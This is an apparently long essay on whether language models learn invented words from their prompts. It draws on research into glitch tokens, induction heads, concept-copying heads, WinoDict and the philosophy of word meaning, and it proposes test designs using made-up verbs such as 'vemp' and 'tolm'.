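GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "EStreamFrame". Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, report work from January 2023 on such anomalous tokens, which GPT-3 models often could not repeat when asked. They suggest that most of these tokens appeared rarely or never in the training text, so the numbers representing them stayed close to their starting values. If that is right, these tokens are real examples of units very close to Marcus's untrained ones.

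Rumbelow and Watkins measured how well three models could repeat strings: the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, and GPT-J, a considerably larger model from another developer. None of them had been trained to follow instructions, so a plain request to repeat a string almost never worked. Instead, the prompt showed three example strings, "Turntable", "expectation" and "215", each followed by an arrow-like sign and the same string again. It ended with the string to repeat and another arrow-like sign, and the model had to continue from there.

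| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings were random-looking mixtures of letters and numbers, so the models are very unlikely to have learned them in training. Even the smallest GPT-2 repeated 89 of them, slightly more than it did with English words, though the difference could be due to chance. Evidently it could copy a string it had not learned, but it needed the tokens to be familiar, as they are in the nonsense strings but not in "EStreamFrame".

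GPT-J, the larger model, repeated every word and every nonsense string but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, while GPT-2 XL repeated half of them. Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain this difference. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same set of numbers to read a token and to write it, while GPT-J uses separate sets, so for a rare token GPT-J has two sets that have had little training. Rumbelow and Watkins did not have counts of how often each token occurred in the training text, so their explanation that the models fail on rare tokens is still a hypothesis. The models did repeat some of the anomalous tokens, so they failed less completely than Marcus's argument would predict for units with no training.

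GPT-3 made stranger errors when asked to repeat certain words. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version trained to follow instructions to repeat "Skydragon", it wrote "slaught". When they asked for "GoldMagikarp", it wrote "You said 'slaught'." They ran many thousands of such requests and estimate that about 15% of the answers contained the fragment "newcom", which appeared in none of the requests. In cases like these, the model gave a suitable reply with the wrong word in it. Invented words made of ordinary tokens don't cause this problem.

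### Copying a three-token word, step by step

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a tokenizer splits "farduddle" into "far", "dud" and "dle". The word appears once in the definition, and later in the text the model has just written "far" again.

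The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "dud" therefore records that "far" came just before it, and the position of "dle" records that "dud" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "far", the induction head searches for a position with "far" before it and finds the first "dud". Olsson and colleagues call this step prefix matching. In the second step, copying, the head raises the probability of the token it found, so the model is likely to write "dud". The program adds "dud" to the text and runs the model again. The same two steps then lead from the second "dud" to "dle", which completes the word.

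These steps don't depend on the meaning of "farduddle". They would be the same if the prompt contained no definition, or if the word's three tokens were replaced with three unrelated ones. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do with repeated sequences of random tokens, and point out that the rule applies whatever the tokens are. Marcus wanted a copying operation to work this way, regardless of content.

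However, an induction head can't explain why the model began the word or where the word stops. After "these crazy", the head has nothing to match unless "crazy" has occurred before, so something else has to make "far" likely. After "dle", the head makes whatever followed the word earlier more likely, which in GPT-3's prompt was a closing quotation mark in one place and "is" in another. GPT-3 wrote a plural "s", so the "s" came from somewhere else.

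Simple copying can also make a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book shortly before and after models acquired induction heads. The models became much better at predicting "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of Mrs Potter, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

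One of GPT-2's mistakes in The Gradient looks much the same. In the prompt, A was bigger than B and B was bigger than C, and the last words were "Therefore A is bigger than". GPT-2 wrote "B". The words "A is bigger than" had already appeared at the start of the prompt, followed by B, so an induction head would favour B. Marcus did not look inside the model, and other explanations are possible, but a model could give this answer without any idea of size.

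### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared quite suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In the same period the models became much better at using what they had already read. The researchers measured this by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. (A nat is a unit on a logarithmic scale, and 0.4 nats means that the correct token's probability is typically about one and a half times as high.)

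The researchers also altered models to test whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement. An induction head needs attention heads in two layers, so one-layer models can't form one, and these models never made the improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models, more than 50,000 times. In the simplest models, which contain only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of earlier text. The researchers had no experiments of this kind for large models, and described the evidence there as correlational.

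*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all the induction heads from larger models that had learned to predict made-up token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way of doing part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

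In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also proposed a theory of why training produces these heads, based on a modified transformer trained on a very simple task. They proved that training can change the model's weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the text's length. A model with attention can learn to copy without a built-in copying rule if copying helps with its training task.

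What this evidence shows depends on how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues counted any benefit from earlier text, and in the Harry Potter passage they examined, most of the changes involved tokens that occur more than once. A head that helps a model with repeated names may not help it use a definition. They did suggest that induction heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones. This might explain why GPT-3's "these crazy farduddles" follows the pattern of the whatpu sentence, but for models of GPT-3's size it remains a plausible guess.

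### Heads that copy spellings and heads that carry meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can copy text in two ways, token by token or by meaning, and that largely different attention heads are responsible for each. Similarly, a person can copy a sentence in an unknown alphabet stroke by stroke, but can copy an English sentence by reading it and writing it down again.

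They looked for the second kind of head with words like "waxwing", the name of a bird, which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained a string of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random string. At the end of the second string, a head that copies token by token should help the model predict only "w", while a head that has picked up the whole word should already be making "ax" more likely at the next step. They took the output of one head at that point, inserted it into a run of the model on a prompt without "waxwing" in its first half, and checked whether this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

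Some heads had this effect, and Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads. With random tokens in place of a real word, the largest effects on the second token were at most a third as big, which suggests that these heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", a concept induction head attends to its last token, where information about the whole word usually collects, while a token-copying head attends to its first.

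Next, the researchers disabled each kind of head in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the model had to continue. The second list gave translations, synonyms or antonyms of the first, or copied it exactly. In Llama 2, disabling the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect exact copying. Disabling the token heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words in both cases, because either kind of head is enough for that. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in the fourth, Pythia, were less clear.

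When 32 of its token heads were disabled, Llama 2 began to paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied exactly. Given a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" aloud as "parrot", and who could still get at the word's meaning but not its letters.

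The information in the concept heads does not seem to be specific to any language. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama 2 was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of another group, called function vector heads, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These heads seem to carry information about which task the prompt calls for, so the task recognition that Reynolds and McDonell described may use mechanisms partly separate from those for copying.

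A model has no stored meaning for an invented word, so it has to copy the spelling by the token route, as it does with the random tokens in the list experiment. Feucht and colleagues used the names of real people and things to find concept heads, so their experiments don't show whether a concept head can carry a meaning that the model has just put together from a definition.

### A false sign of word learning in small models

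Earlier text can also have effects that look like word learning when the model hasn't learned the word. A child who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object, and hears someone say "dax", tends to assume that the dax is the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) examined whether language models learn this habit from text alone.

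Cacioli trained 45 small models with GPT-2's design on about four million words of speech addressed to American children. There were five models for each combination of three sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, and three lengths of training. The first test used only familiar nouns. Cacioli gave each model the text "there is a cup and a book. this is a", and then the same text with "that is a cup" inserted in the middle. If the model had learned that different objects tend to have different names, the insertion should have made "cup" less likely at the end.

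For every combination of size and training, the insertion made the repeated noun more likely in 85% to 100% of cases. This is repetition priming, in which a word becomes more probable because it has just occurred. Further repetitions strengthened the effect. The effect fits the training text, since adults often repeat themselves when talking to small children. On average, a noun from the test had a 36% chance of appearing again within three sentences. Models that predicted the training language better showed weaker priming, but none of the nine combinations showed mutual exclusivity.

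The second test used invented words. The full prompt introduced a familiar object and an object with an invented name, then used a second invented word and ended with a gap. A model passed an item if it gave the second invented word a higher probability than the familiar noun. Passing could look like a preference for matching new words with new things. With the full prompt, the models passed an average of 2.7 items out of eight. When Cacioli removed the familiar object, so that there was nothing to choose between, the average rose to 6.0.

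Priming by exact repetition does not explain that rise well. The second invented word always came just before the gap, but when Cacioli removed the first sentence, the models passed only 3.1 items. The rise depended on the presence of another invented word. Cacioli explains that the models represented the invented words with similar numbers, so having one in the text made the others more likely, and the apparent matching of words with objects was a side effect.

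These models are tiny compared with even the smallest GPT-2, and their invented words were not typical. Cacioli made each word a single new, untrained token and assigned it numbers close to those of a rare noun. A word that a tokenizer splits into familiar pieces might behave differently. The same check would work on larger models, and it resembles the no-definition control that the GPT-3 experiment lacked.

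### What copying leaves unexplained

Induction heads can explain how GPT-3 spelled "farduddles", apart from the final s, but not how it wrote a scene that fit the definition. Judging by Marcus's tests, GPT-2 was weak at fitting its text to the information in a prompt, since it would repeat a name but not stay consistent with the facts given about it.

The two routes that Feucht and colleagues found suggest how a model might use a definition to write a fitting sentence. The definition of "farduddle" consists of familiar words, so concept heads could carry their meaning, jumping up and down, to the place where the model is writing. Token heads could then supply the spelling of "farduddle", substituting the invented word for the familiar phrase.

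If so, a model with its token heads disabled should still write about an excited child, but it would say the child jumps up and down instead of using the invented word. Nobody seems to have tried this with a word defined in the prompt.

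## What counts as having learned a word, and which tests would show it

Suppose someone disabled a model's token heads, and the model then described a child jumping up and down instead of using the word "farduddles". Some researchers would say that the model had learned the word, and others that it had merely found a familiar phrase for it. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about the mechanism, because "learned" can mean several things.

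Someone who has just met the word "farduddle" can at least repeat it and form its plural. Using it in a sentence that suits its meaning is a little harder. Beyond that, they may be able to infer that a girl doing farduddles keeps leaving the ground, decide whether hopping fast on one leg counts, produce the word when they hear about a boy bouncing on the spot, and remember it next week. GPT-3's sentence about the little sister is good evidence that the model can repeat and inflect the word, and weaker evidence that it can use the word appropriately. OpenAI did not test the other abilities.

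### What knowing a word involves

Spelling and grammar are the easiest to exclude from what counts as having learned a word. Rodd's encyclopedia entry *Word Meaning* (2026) defines a word's meaning as the knowledge that goes with its form, covering what the word refers to and how people use and understand it. Rodd notes that researchers usually distinguish this knowledge from grammatical information.

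The philosopher Diego Marconi divided knowledge of a word's meaning into two abilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) explains. Inferential competence is knowing how a word connects with other words, for example that an apple is a fruit. Referential competence is knowing how a word connects with things. A post on the Brains blog, *lexical competence*, divides referential competence into naming, such as saying "apple" on seeing one, and application, such as picking out an apple on hearing the word. Brain injuries can destroy either competence and spare the other. Healthy people differ too, since someone who has lived among manatees may recognise one more reliably than a zoologist who knows them from books.

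A tester can't show someone farduddling to a model that reads only text. The tester can describe the scene and ask for the word, but this is only a rough equivalent of naming, because the description already puts the scene into words. With a model that accepts images, the tester could use a picture.

Inferences are easier to test in text. Rudolf Carnap proposed writing them as rules called meaning postulates, such as ∀x (bachelor(x) ⊃ ~married(x)), or "no bachelor is married." A similar rule for "farduddle" would be that anyone doing one is jumping. The tester can then ask a question with a definite answer, and nobody has to judge whether a sentence sounds right. Deciding which inferences belong to the meaning is difficult. W. V. Quine argued that no scientifically respectable criterion separates what is true because of a word's meaning from what is simply true. For example, whether a girl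 will be out of breath after fifty farduddles depends on facts about lungs as well as on the word. A tester can avoid most of this trouble by asking only about what the definition states, then repeating the question with the definition's wording in place of the invented word. If the model fails both versions, the invented word isn't the cause.

Hilary Putnam set a fairly low standard for knowing a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a competent speaker needs to know the word's stereotype, a rough description of the typical case. The stereotypical tiger is striped and fierce and lives in the jungle, although some tigers are albino and some live in zoos. Someone who thinks manatees are household appliances is not competent with the word "manatee". GPT-3's sentence about the Burringo would fit any car, so it shows knowledge of only part of the stereotype.

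Tyler Burge argued that a word's meaning also depends on the speaker's community. Someone who believes that arthritis can affect muscles still means arthritis by "arthritis", but has a false belief about it. An invented word has no such community, so only the person who wrote the prompt decides what it means. This makes scoring simpler than with real words.

The children in Carey and Bartlett's study learned "chromium" piecemeal, and *How Children Learn Words* (Miller and Gildea, 1987) describes the errors that partial knowledge causes. A child may overextend a word, calling a tomato an apple, or underextend it, refusing to call a green apple an apple. Overextension shows up in what children say, but to find underextension someone has to show the child a green apple and ask whether it is an apple. GPT-3 generated the scenes in its sentences itself, so those sentences could not have revealed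 underextension.

Miller and Gildea also report a common vocabulary test, which counts a word as known if the reader can recognise which of four definitions is closest to its meaning. The average American high school graduate knows about 40,000 words by this measure. The test would not show whether a model had learned a word defined in its prompt, because the model could match the right option to that definition.

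### Does learning require a change in the weights?

One argument would make most of these tests unnecessary:

1. To learn a word is to undergo a change that lasts.
2. In a language model, only a change in the weights lasts.
3. A prompt does not change the weights.
4. Therefore a model does not learn a word from its prompt.

Writers on language models differ on whether in-context learning counts as learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it does not update the model's parameters, and suggests viewing it as a way to activate knowledge from training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "an exciting new type of learning" but also describes the examples in a prompt as activating the right part of what the model already knows. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025), a paper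 on models of biological sequences, says that learning "in the traditional sense" means updating weights, and calls in-context learning an "emergent form" of learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to a context and learn from it, which makes it learning by definition. Usage is too varied to settle the question, but activating old knowledge can't by itself supply the meaning of a new word.

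Premise 3 is true of the stored weights. The prompt changes only the model's internal representations. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes this as an inner loop, as opposed to the outer loop of training.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, go further and show that running a model with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with different weights. The core of the algebra is short. In each layer of a transformer, attention passes a list of numbers to a small network called an MLP, which starts by multiplying the list by a table of weights, W. Call the list a if the prompt has no definition, and a′ if it has one. With the definition, the MLP computes Wa′. It would get the same result without the definition if its weights were W + ΔW, where

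ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), the difference that the definition made.

This may help explain how in-context learning works, but it is a weak reply to the argument. The stored weights stay the same, and the change disappears when the prompt is removed. ΔW also depends on a, so it differs at each position in the text, and no single change to the weights corresponds to knowing the word. The algebra also works for any earlier text, including gibberish, so the equivalence doesn't show that the model learned anything in particular.

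Premise 1 is easier to attack. Suppose a woman with severe amnesia has lunch with a friend, who tells her what a farduddle is. She uses the word correctly for the rest of the meal, and objects when her friend applies it to a cartwheel. By the next morning she has forgotten it. If learning has to last, she never learned the word. But she did not know it before lunch, and during lunch she seemed to know it as well as her friend did.

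A real patient might not manage this unaided. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reports that people with amnesia can usually hold a small amount of information in mind as well as anyone, and that the patient known as H.M. could repeat a short string of digits if nobody distracted him. Avoiding distraction for a whole lunch would be hard. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* also reports that patients have trouble working out who is meant in two-sentence dialogues, such as one in which Melissa plays the violin for Debbie and the next sentence begins with "She". The woman would probably need a card with the definition beside her plate. The card would make her more like a language model, which has the definition in its prompt throughout.

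Researchers who study amnesia tend to use "learn" as premise 1 does. The review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which H.M. and seven healthy people read aloud the definitions of eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". The healthy people took 7.3 trials on average to reach the required standard, and could then use the words in new sentences. H.M. had learned none of the words when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. He presumably understood at least some of the definitions as he read them, but the researchers did not count that as learning.

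Retention isn't sufficient either. In the vanishing cues method, a trainer shows a patient a definition with its term, removes letters from the term as the patient succeeds, and puts some back after an error. Four people with severe amnesia learned some computer vocabulary this way. But Duff and colleagues note that what patients learn by such methods is often rigid unless the training is varied. A patient who can complete the practised definition with "boot" but can't use the word in any other setting has the lasting change that the woman at lunch lacks, but is missing her flexible use and so much of what we normally mean by knowing a word.

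Patients do much better with names they make up themselves. Four people with amnesia played a game in which they told a partner how to arrange cards showing abstract figures. They invented labels, such as "siesta man" for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree, and shortened them from round to round as quickly as healthy players did. The benefit was still present six months later, and in one patient after two years. When the partners made up the labels instead, the patients learned little. Duff and colleagues explain that "siesta man" builds on what the patient already sees in the figure, while someone else's label is an arbitrary pairing. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* reports that even with their own labels, patients did not consistently use forms like "the siesta man", which mark a label as one that both players already know.

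Healthy people also go through an intermediate stage. Davis and Gaskell (2009), in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, propose that a new word such as "blog" at first depends on the hippocampus, as a memory of the occasion when a person met it. The cortex takes it over more slowly, partly during sleep. Until then, when the person listens to speech, the new word does not compete with similar-sounding words the way familiar words do. Yet most people would say on the first day that they had learned what a blog is. Gaskell (2024), in *EPS mid-career prize*, says that later work has challenged a hard division between the hippocampal and cortical routes. Learning does not have to be gradual either, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions evidence that people discover some meanings in a single "aha" moment.

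The comparison with a model is imperfect, because the hippocampus changes when it stores a word, and a model's weights don't change when it reads one in a prompt. I think the fixed weights show only that the model hasn't learned the word in the sense of keeping it, so it will need the definition again in a new conversation. We still have to test what it can do with the word while the definition is in the prompt.

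### Is a synonym swap enough?

The other argument concerns what the model does while it still has the definition:

1. The definition brings to mind a familiar word or phrase.
2. The model can already write good sentences with that phrase.
3. Putting the invented word in place of the phrase produces a good sentence with the invented word.
4. A system can make this replacement without knowing what either expression means.
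5. Therefore a good sentence does not show that the model has learned the word.

Children behave much as premises 1 to 3 describe. Schools often ask them to look up a word and write a sentence with it, which is almost exactly what OpenAI asked of GPT-3. Miller and Gildea read several thousand such sentences by fifth- and sixth-graders and concluded that the exercise was a waste of time. One girl looked up "erode", found "eat out" among the definitions, thought of the sentence "Our family eats out a lot", and wrote "Our family erodes a lot." Another child found "stir up" under "stimulate" and wrote "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup."

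The same thing happened when the children saw the word in a sentence instead of reading its definition. From "The king's brother tried to usurp the throne" they gathered that "usurp" means "take", and wrote about thieves trying to usurp money from a safe. Three example sentences worked no better than one. The children wrote better sentences from an example than from a definition, but many of these copied the pattern of the example, so Miller and Gildea would not conclude that they had learned more about the meaning. The same caution applies to GPT-3's sentence about whatpus.

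GPT-3 wrote nothing as odd as "Our family erodes a lot", but the definitions it was given were short and contained few misleading phrases. The definition of "farduddle", for example, has nothing like the "eat out" in a dictionary entry for "erode", which can be misread as dining at a restaurant.

Premise 4 is true of the find-and-replace function in a word processor. If it is set to replace "jump up and down" with "farduddle", it will turn "The children jump up and down when it snows" into "The children farduddle when it snows", which is a good sentence. It will also turn "Oil prices jump up and down" into "Oil prices farduddle", and it will miss "jumping up and down" because the letters don't match. The function hasn't learned anything, but it also didn't write the sentence about the snow. A person who knew about children and jumping wrote it. A language model writes the sentence as well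 as making the replacement, so find-and-replace is a poor comparison for the model's whole task.

A better comparison is an adult learning a synonym. Someone who knows "couch" and learns "sofa" adds only one new pairing, but she can adjust the grammar, understand the word when others use it, and point to a sofa, none of which the program can do. Michael Dummett held that for a word with a definition, such as "aunt" for "sister of a parent", the defining phrase specifies what a speaker must understand to understand the word. If he is right, someone who understands the whole phrase and treats the word as equivalent to it has fully learned the word.

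So the conclusion in line 5 is correct about the evidence, but it doesn't follow that the model has not learned the word. No test with invented words will satisfy a sceptic who doubts that models understand any word, even "jump". But we can test whether a model uses the whole definition or only a convenient part of it, as the girl did with "erode".

### What each explanation predicts

The invented verb "vemp" means to lend someone else something you are borrowing, and "tolm" means to give something back later than you promised. The nearest familiar expressions, "lend" and "give back", each cover only part of the definition. In the table, "substitution" means using the nearest familiar expression, as the children did.

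| Test | Copying predicts | Substitution predicts | Learning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the definition | No change | A fall to whatever the word's form and the sentence suggest | The same fall |
| Exchange the definitions of two invented words | No change | Answers follow the new definitions, roughly | Answers follow the new definitions |
| Redefine a familiar word | The usual meaning stays | The new meaning, roughly | The new meaning, perhaps with slips |
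| Ask for an answer that never contains the new word | Guesses | Errors where the familiar expression and the definition differ | Correct answers in both kinds of case |
| Ask a question that combines two new words | Guesses | Errors if either familiar expression leaves out something relevant | Correct answers |
| Ask for a form the prompt never showed | The form in the prompt | Usually the right form | Usually the right form |
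| Describe a situation and ask for the word | Either word, at random | The right word, but also in cases that fit only part of the definition | The word only where the whole definition fits |

In the fourth test, an experimenter might tell a model that Ana vemped a ladder to Carl, then ask whether the ladder belongs to Ana. The correct answer is no, because Ana is borrowing it herself. A model that has replaced "vemped" with "lent" will probably say yes, since people mostly lend what they own. Both readings give the same answer to whether Carl should return the ladder, so a good test needs questions like the first and can use ones like the second for comparison.

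In the no-definition control, the model answers the question about who owns the ladder again, this time without the definitions. The words "to Carl" suggest that something passed from Ana to Carl, so a model may guess that she gave, sold or lent it to him. It could get some answers right this way, and the control measures how many. In the exchange test, the model reads that Ben lent Ana a ladder and that Ana tolmed it, then answers who has it now. With the original definitions, the answer is Ben. With the definitions exchanged, it is someone Ana has passed the ladder on to. A model that gives the same answer both times isn't using the definitions.

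In the redefinition test, we might tell the model that "paint" means "give back later than promised", then ask whether the ladder might still be wet after Ana painted it yesterday. Nothing in the new meaning suggests that it would. A person would probably slip now and then out of habit, whereas a find-and-replace program would not. Occasional slips are therefore poor evidence against learning, and perfect performance does not rule out substitution.

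One question can test both verbs: "Ana vemped a ladder to Carl, and Carl tolmed it. Who has the ladder now, and is that person its owner?" Ana has the ladder but doesn't own it. The model needs the meaning of "tolm" to work out who has the ladder and the meaning of "vemp" to work out that Ana doesn't own it. If it read the verbs as "lent" and "gave back", it would get the first answer right and the second wrong. To also catch a model that reads "tolm" as "give back", the tester can ask whether Carl kept his promise.

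Asking for a new form of the word gives much less information. If the prompt contains "vemp" but not "vemped", and the model completes "Yesterday Ana ..." with "vemped", it has done more than repeat a string. But a model that had not been given the definition could do this too, just as the children in Berko's study could form the plural "wugs" whatever "wug" meant.

In the last test, the tester describes a neighbour who has borrowed Ben's drill and hands it to her brother for the weekend, then asks which of the two verbs fits, if either. The right answer is "vemp". Next, the tester describes Ben lending out his own drill. Neither verb fits, but a model that treats "vemp" as "lend" will choose it anyway. This is the overextension that Miller and Gildea describe, and the test can detect it only if "neither" is an allowed answer. The descriptions should avoid "lend" and "borrow" where possible,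 or the model can choose a verb by matching words with the definition.

Only the questions about ownership and promises, and the one about the drill that Ben owns, distinguish learning the word from substituting a familiar expression for it, because in those questions the familiar expression gives the wrong answer. One can easily write a test that has no such questions. A model that works through a problem before answering can also replace the word with its whole definition, and it will then pass every question. On Dummett's view, this doesn't count against the model having learned the word, provided it can handle the familiar words in the definition.

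### How many invented words a test needs

Five trials are too few to show that a model uses a word almost perfectly, even if all five sentences are good. If a model succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. An exact two-sided 95% confidence interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so after n successes in n trials, the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025, which is 0.025 to the power 1/n.

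For five successes in five, this gives 48%, so a model that fails slightly more than half the time would still match GPT-3's result one time in 40. Six in six raises the limit only to 54%. Twenty in 20 raises it to 83%, and excluding success rates below 90% takes 36 in 36. A single failure among the 36 lowers the limit to about 85%.

A model that guesses will get five yes-or-no questions all right once in 32 attempts on average, so the ladder questions should ask for a name wherever possible. The control also needs enough trials. Suppose a model gets five out of five words right when given their definitions, and is then tested on five other words without definitions. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the model gets at most one of the second five right. If it gets two right, a difference at least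 this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent, which GPT-3's were not. Running one word 36 times mostly shows how reliably the model handles that word. To find out about invented words in general, the tester needs many different words, with different kinds of definitions.

### Invented operations instead of invented words

Nostalgebraist proposed a fake-arithmetic test for GPT-3 that applies the same reasoning to symbols. If the prompt gives the plus sign an unusual meaning, knowing ordinary arithmetic no longer helps, and the model needs a general ability to learn a formal system from what it reads.

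nostalgebraist derived three predictions from the idea of a general ability. GPT-3 should do about as well on fake arithmetic as on real arithmetic, or only a little worse. It should do far better than random guessing. And its scores should depend more on how simple the fake system is than on how closely it resembles the real one.

The third prediction concerns two operations. The first always gives the first of two numbers, so that 14 and 23 make 14. It is very simple but quite unlike addition. The second adds the numbers unless both are odd, in which case it multiplies them. It is more complicated but agrees with addition about three quarters of the time. A general reasoner should find the first operation easier, whereas a model that falls back on ordinary addition should score much better on the second. Invented words allow a parallel test. A model that substitutes a familiar word should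 do best when the invented word is close to it in meaning, however complicated the remaining difference, while a model that learns the new word should do well whenever the definition is simple.

One commenter on the post suggested using a new symbol such as @ and saying explicitly that the operation was made up, so that the model would not do ordinary arithmetic. That seems fair, but it replaces the equivalent of a redefined familiar word with an invented one, which makes the test easier because the plus sign's usual meaning no longer interferes.

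Another commenter objected that many people would fail. Working out an unknown operation from a few examples is the kind of problem found in IQ tests, and we don't usually say that people who get it wrong can't reason. This is a good reason not to treat failure as proof that a model lacks general reasoning. Success is just as informative, though, and the objection applies less to invented words, because the prompt states their meaning. But Miller and Gildea's fifth-graders also had the meaning in front of them, and wrote "Our family erodes a lot." Testers who want to know what a model's mistakes mean should give people the same questions.

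## Tests in which the answer depends on the definition

GPT-3 wrote its own sentence about farduddles, and that sentence would have made sense if the word meant almost any energetic movement. WinoDict, a test that researchers at Google built two years later, supplies both the definition and the sentence. The model must then choose between two answers to a question, and the definition determines which is right. In *WINODICT*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM both did far worse with invented words than with ordinary ones. Both models are now long out of date, and newer ones do much better on similar tests.

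### From "feared" to "plested"

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Pairs like this make up the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense. WinoGrande, a later and much larger collection, replaces the pronoun with a blank. It also excludes sentences in which the key word and the correct noun tend to occur together in ordinary text, because a model could answer those by association.

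Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced the key word in each sentence with an invented one and supplied a definition from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. "Feared" became "plested", with "to plest" defined as "to be scared of, or want to avoid an object", and "advocated" became "sparned", with "to sparn" defined as "to publicly recommend or support". They used only pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, which left 180 of the 273 Winograd sentences and 316 of the 12,282 in WinoGrande, 496 in all. The new word is an adjective in more than half of them.

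A simple program made up the words from letter sequences common in English and added endings such as the "-ed" in "plested". The researchers discarded any word with a three-letter sequence that appears in no English word. They repeated the main experiments with five sets of invented words and averaged the results, so a few lucky spellings could not have decided the outcome.

Without the definitions, a model has no basis for answering differently for "plested" and "sparned". If it chooses the councilmen both times, it gets one of the pair right and the other wrong. To score above 50%, it has to change its answer when the definition changes.

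### How the scoring works

The models did not write their answers. For each item, the researchers put each of the two candidates in place of the pronoun and compared how probable the model found the text that followed. Let x be the opening of the sentence, up to "because". Let o₁ be "the city councilmen", o₂ "the demonstrators", y the ending "plested violence", and d the definition of "plest". In the main version of the test the definition comes after the sentence, and the score is

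S = ln P(y, d | x, o₁) − ln P(y, d | x, o₂).

P(y, d | x, o₁) is the probability that the model gives to the ending and the definition together, after reading that the councilmen refused the permit because the councilmen ... The model gives each token a probability in turn, so ln P is a sum with one term for each token. An S above zero counts as choosing the councilmen, which is correct for "plested", while the correct answer for "sparned" requires an S below zero.

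Suppose the ending and definition have a probability of 3 in 10²⁰ after "the city councilmen" and 1 in 10²⁰ after "the demonstrators". Both probabilities are tiny, as they would be for any exact sequence of about 20 tokens, but S is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the model passes.

The score can also be written as a sum:

S = [ln P(y | x, o₁) − ln P(y | x, o₂)] + [ln P(d | x, o₁, y) − ln P(d | x, o₂, y)].

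The bracket without d compares how well "plested violence" fits each candidate before the model has seen what "plest" means, so it should contain little useful information. The score depends almost entirely on the bracket with d, which compares how predictable the definition is after a sentence in which the councilmen plested violence and after one in which the demonstrators did. In this version, the model reads the sentence before the definition, so the score measures how well the sentence helps it predict the definition, not whether it can apply a definition it has already read.

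### What the models scored in 2022

The models in this table had five solved items in their prompts, and the people had none. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Winograd, invented word | Winograd, original word | WinoGrande, invented word | WinoGrande, original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 59.1 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 67.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 70.3 | 92.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
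| PaLM, 540 billion | 78.6 | 95.6 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| People | 91.7 | 96.5 | 83.3 | 94.0 |

Eisenschlos and colleagues describe a consistent gap of 18 points or more between invented and original words. In their own results, the best model's gap is 17 points on both sets of sentences, which is still large. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to chance.

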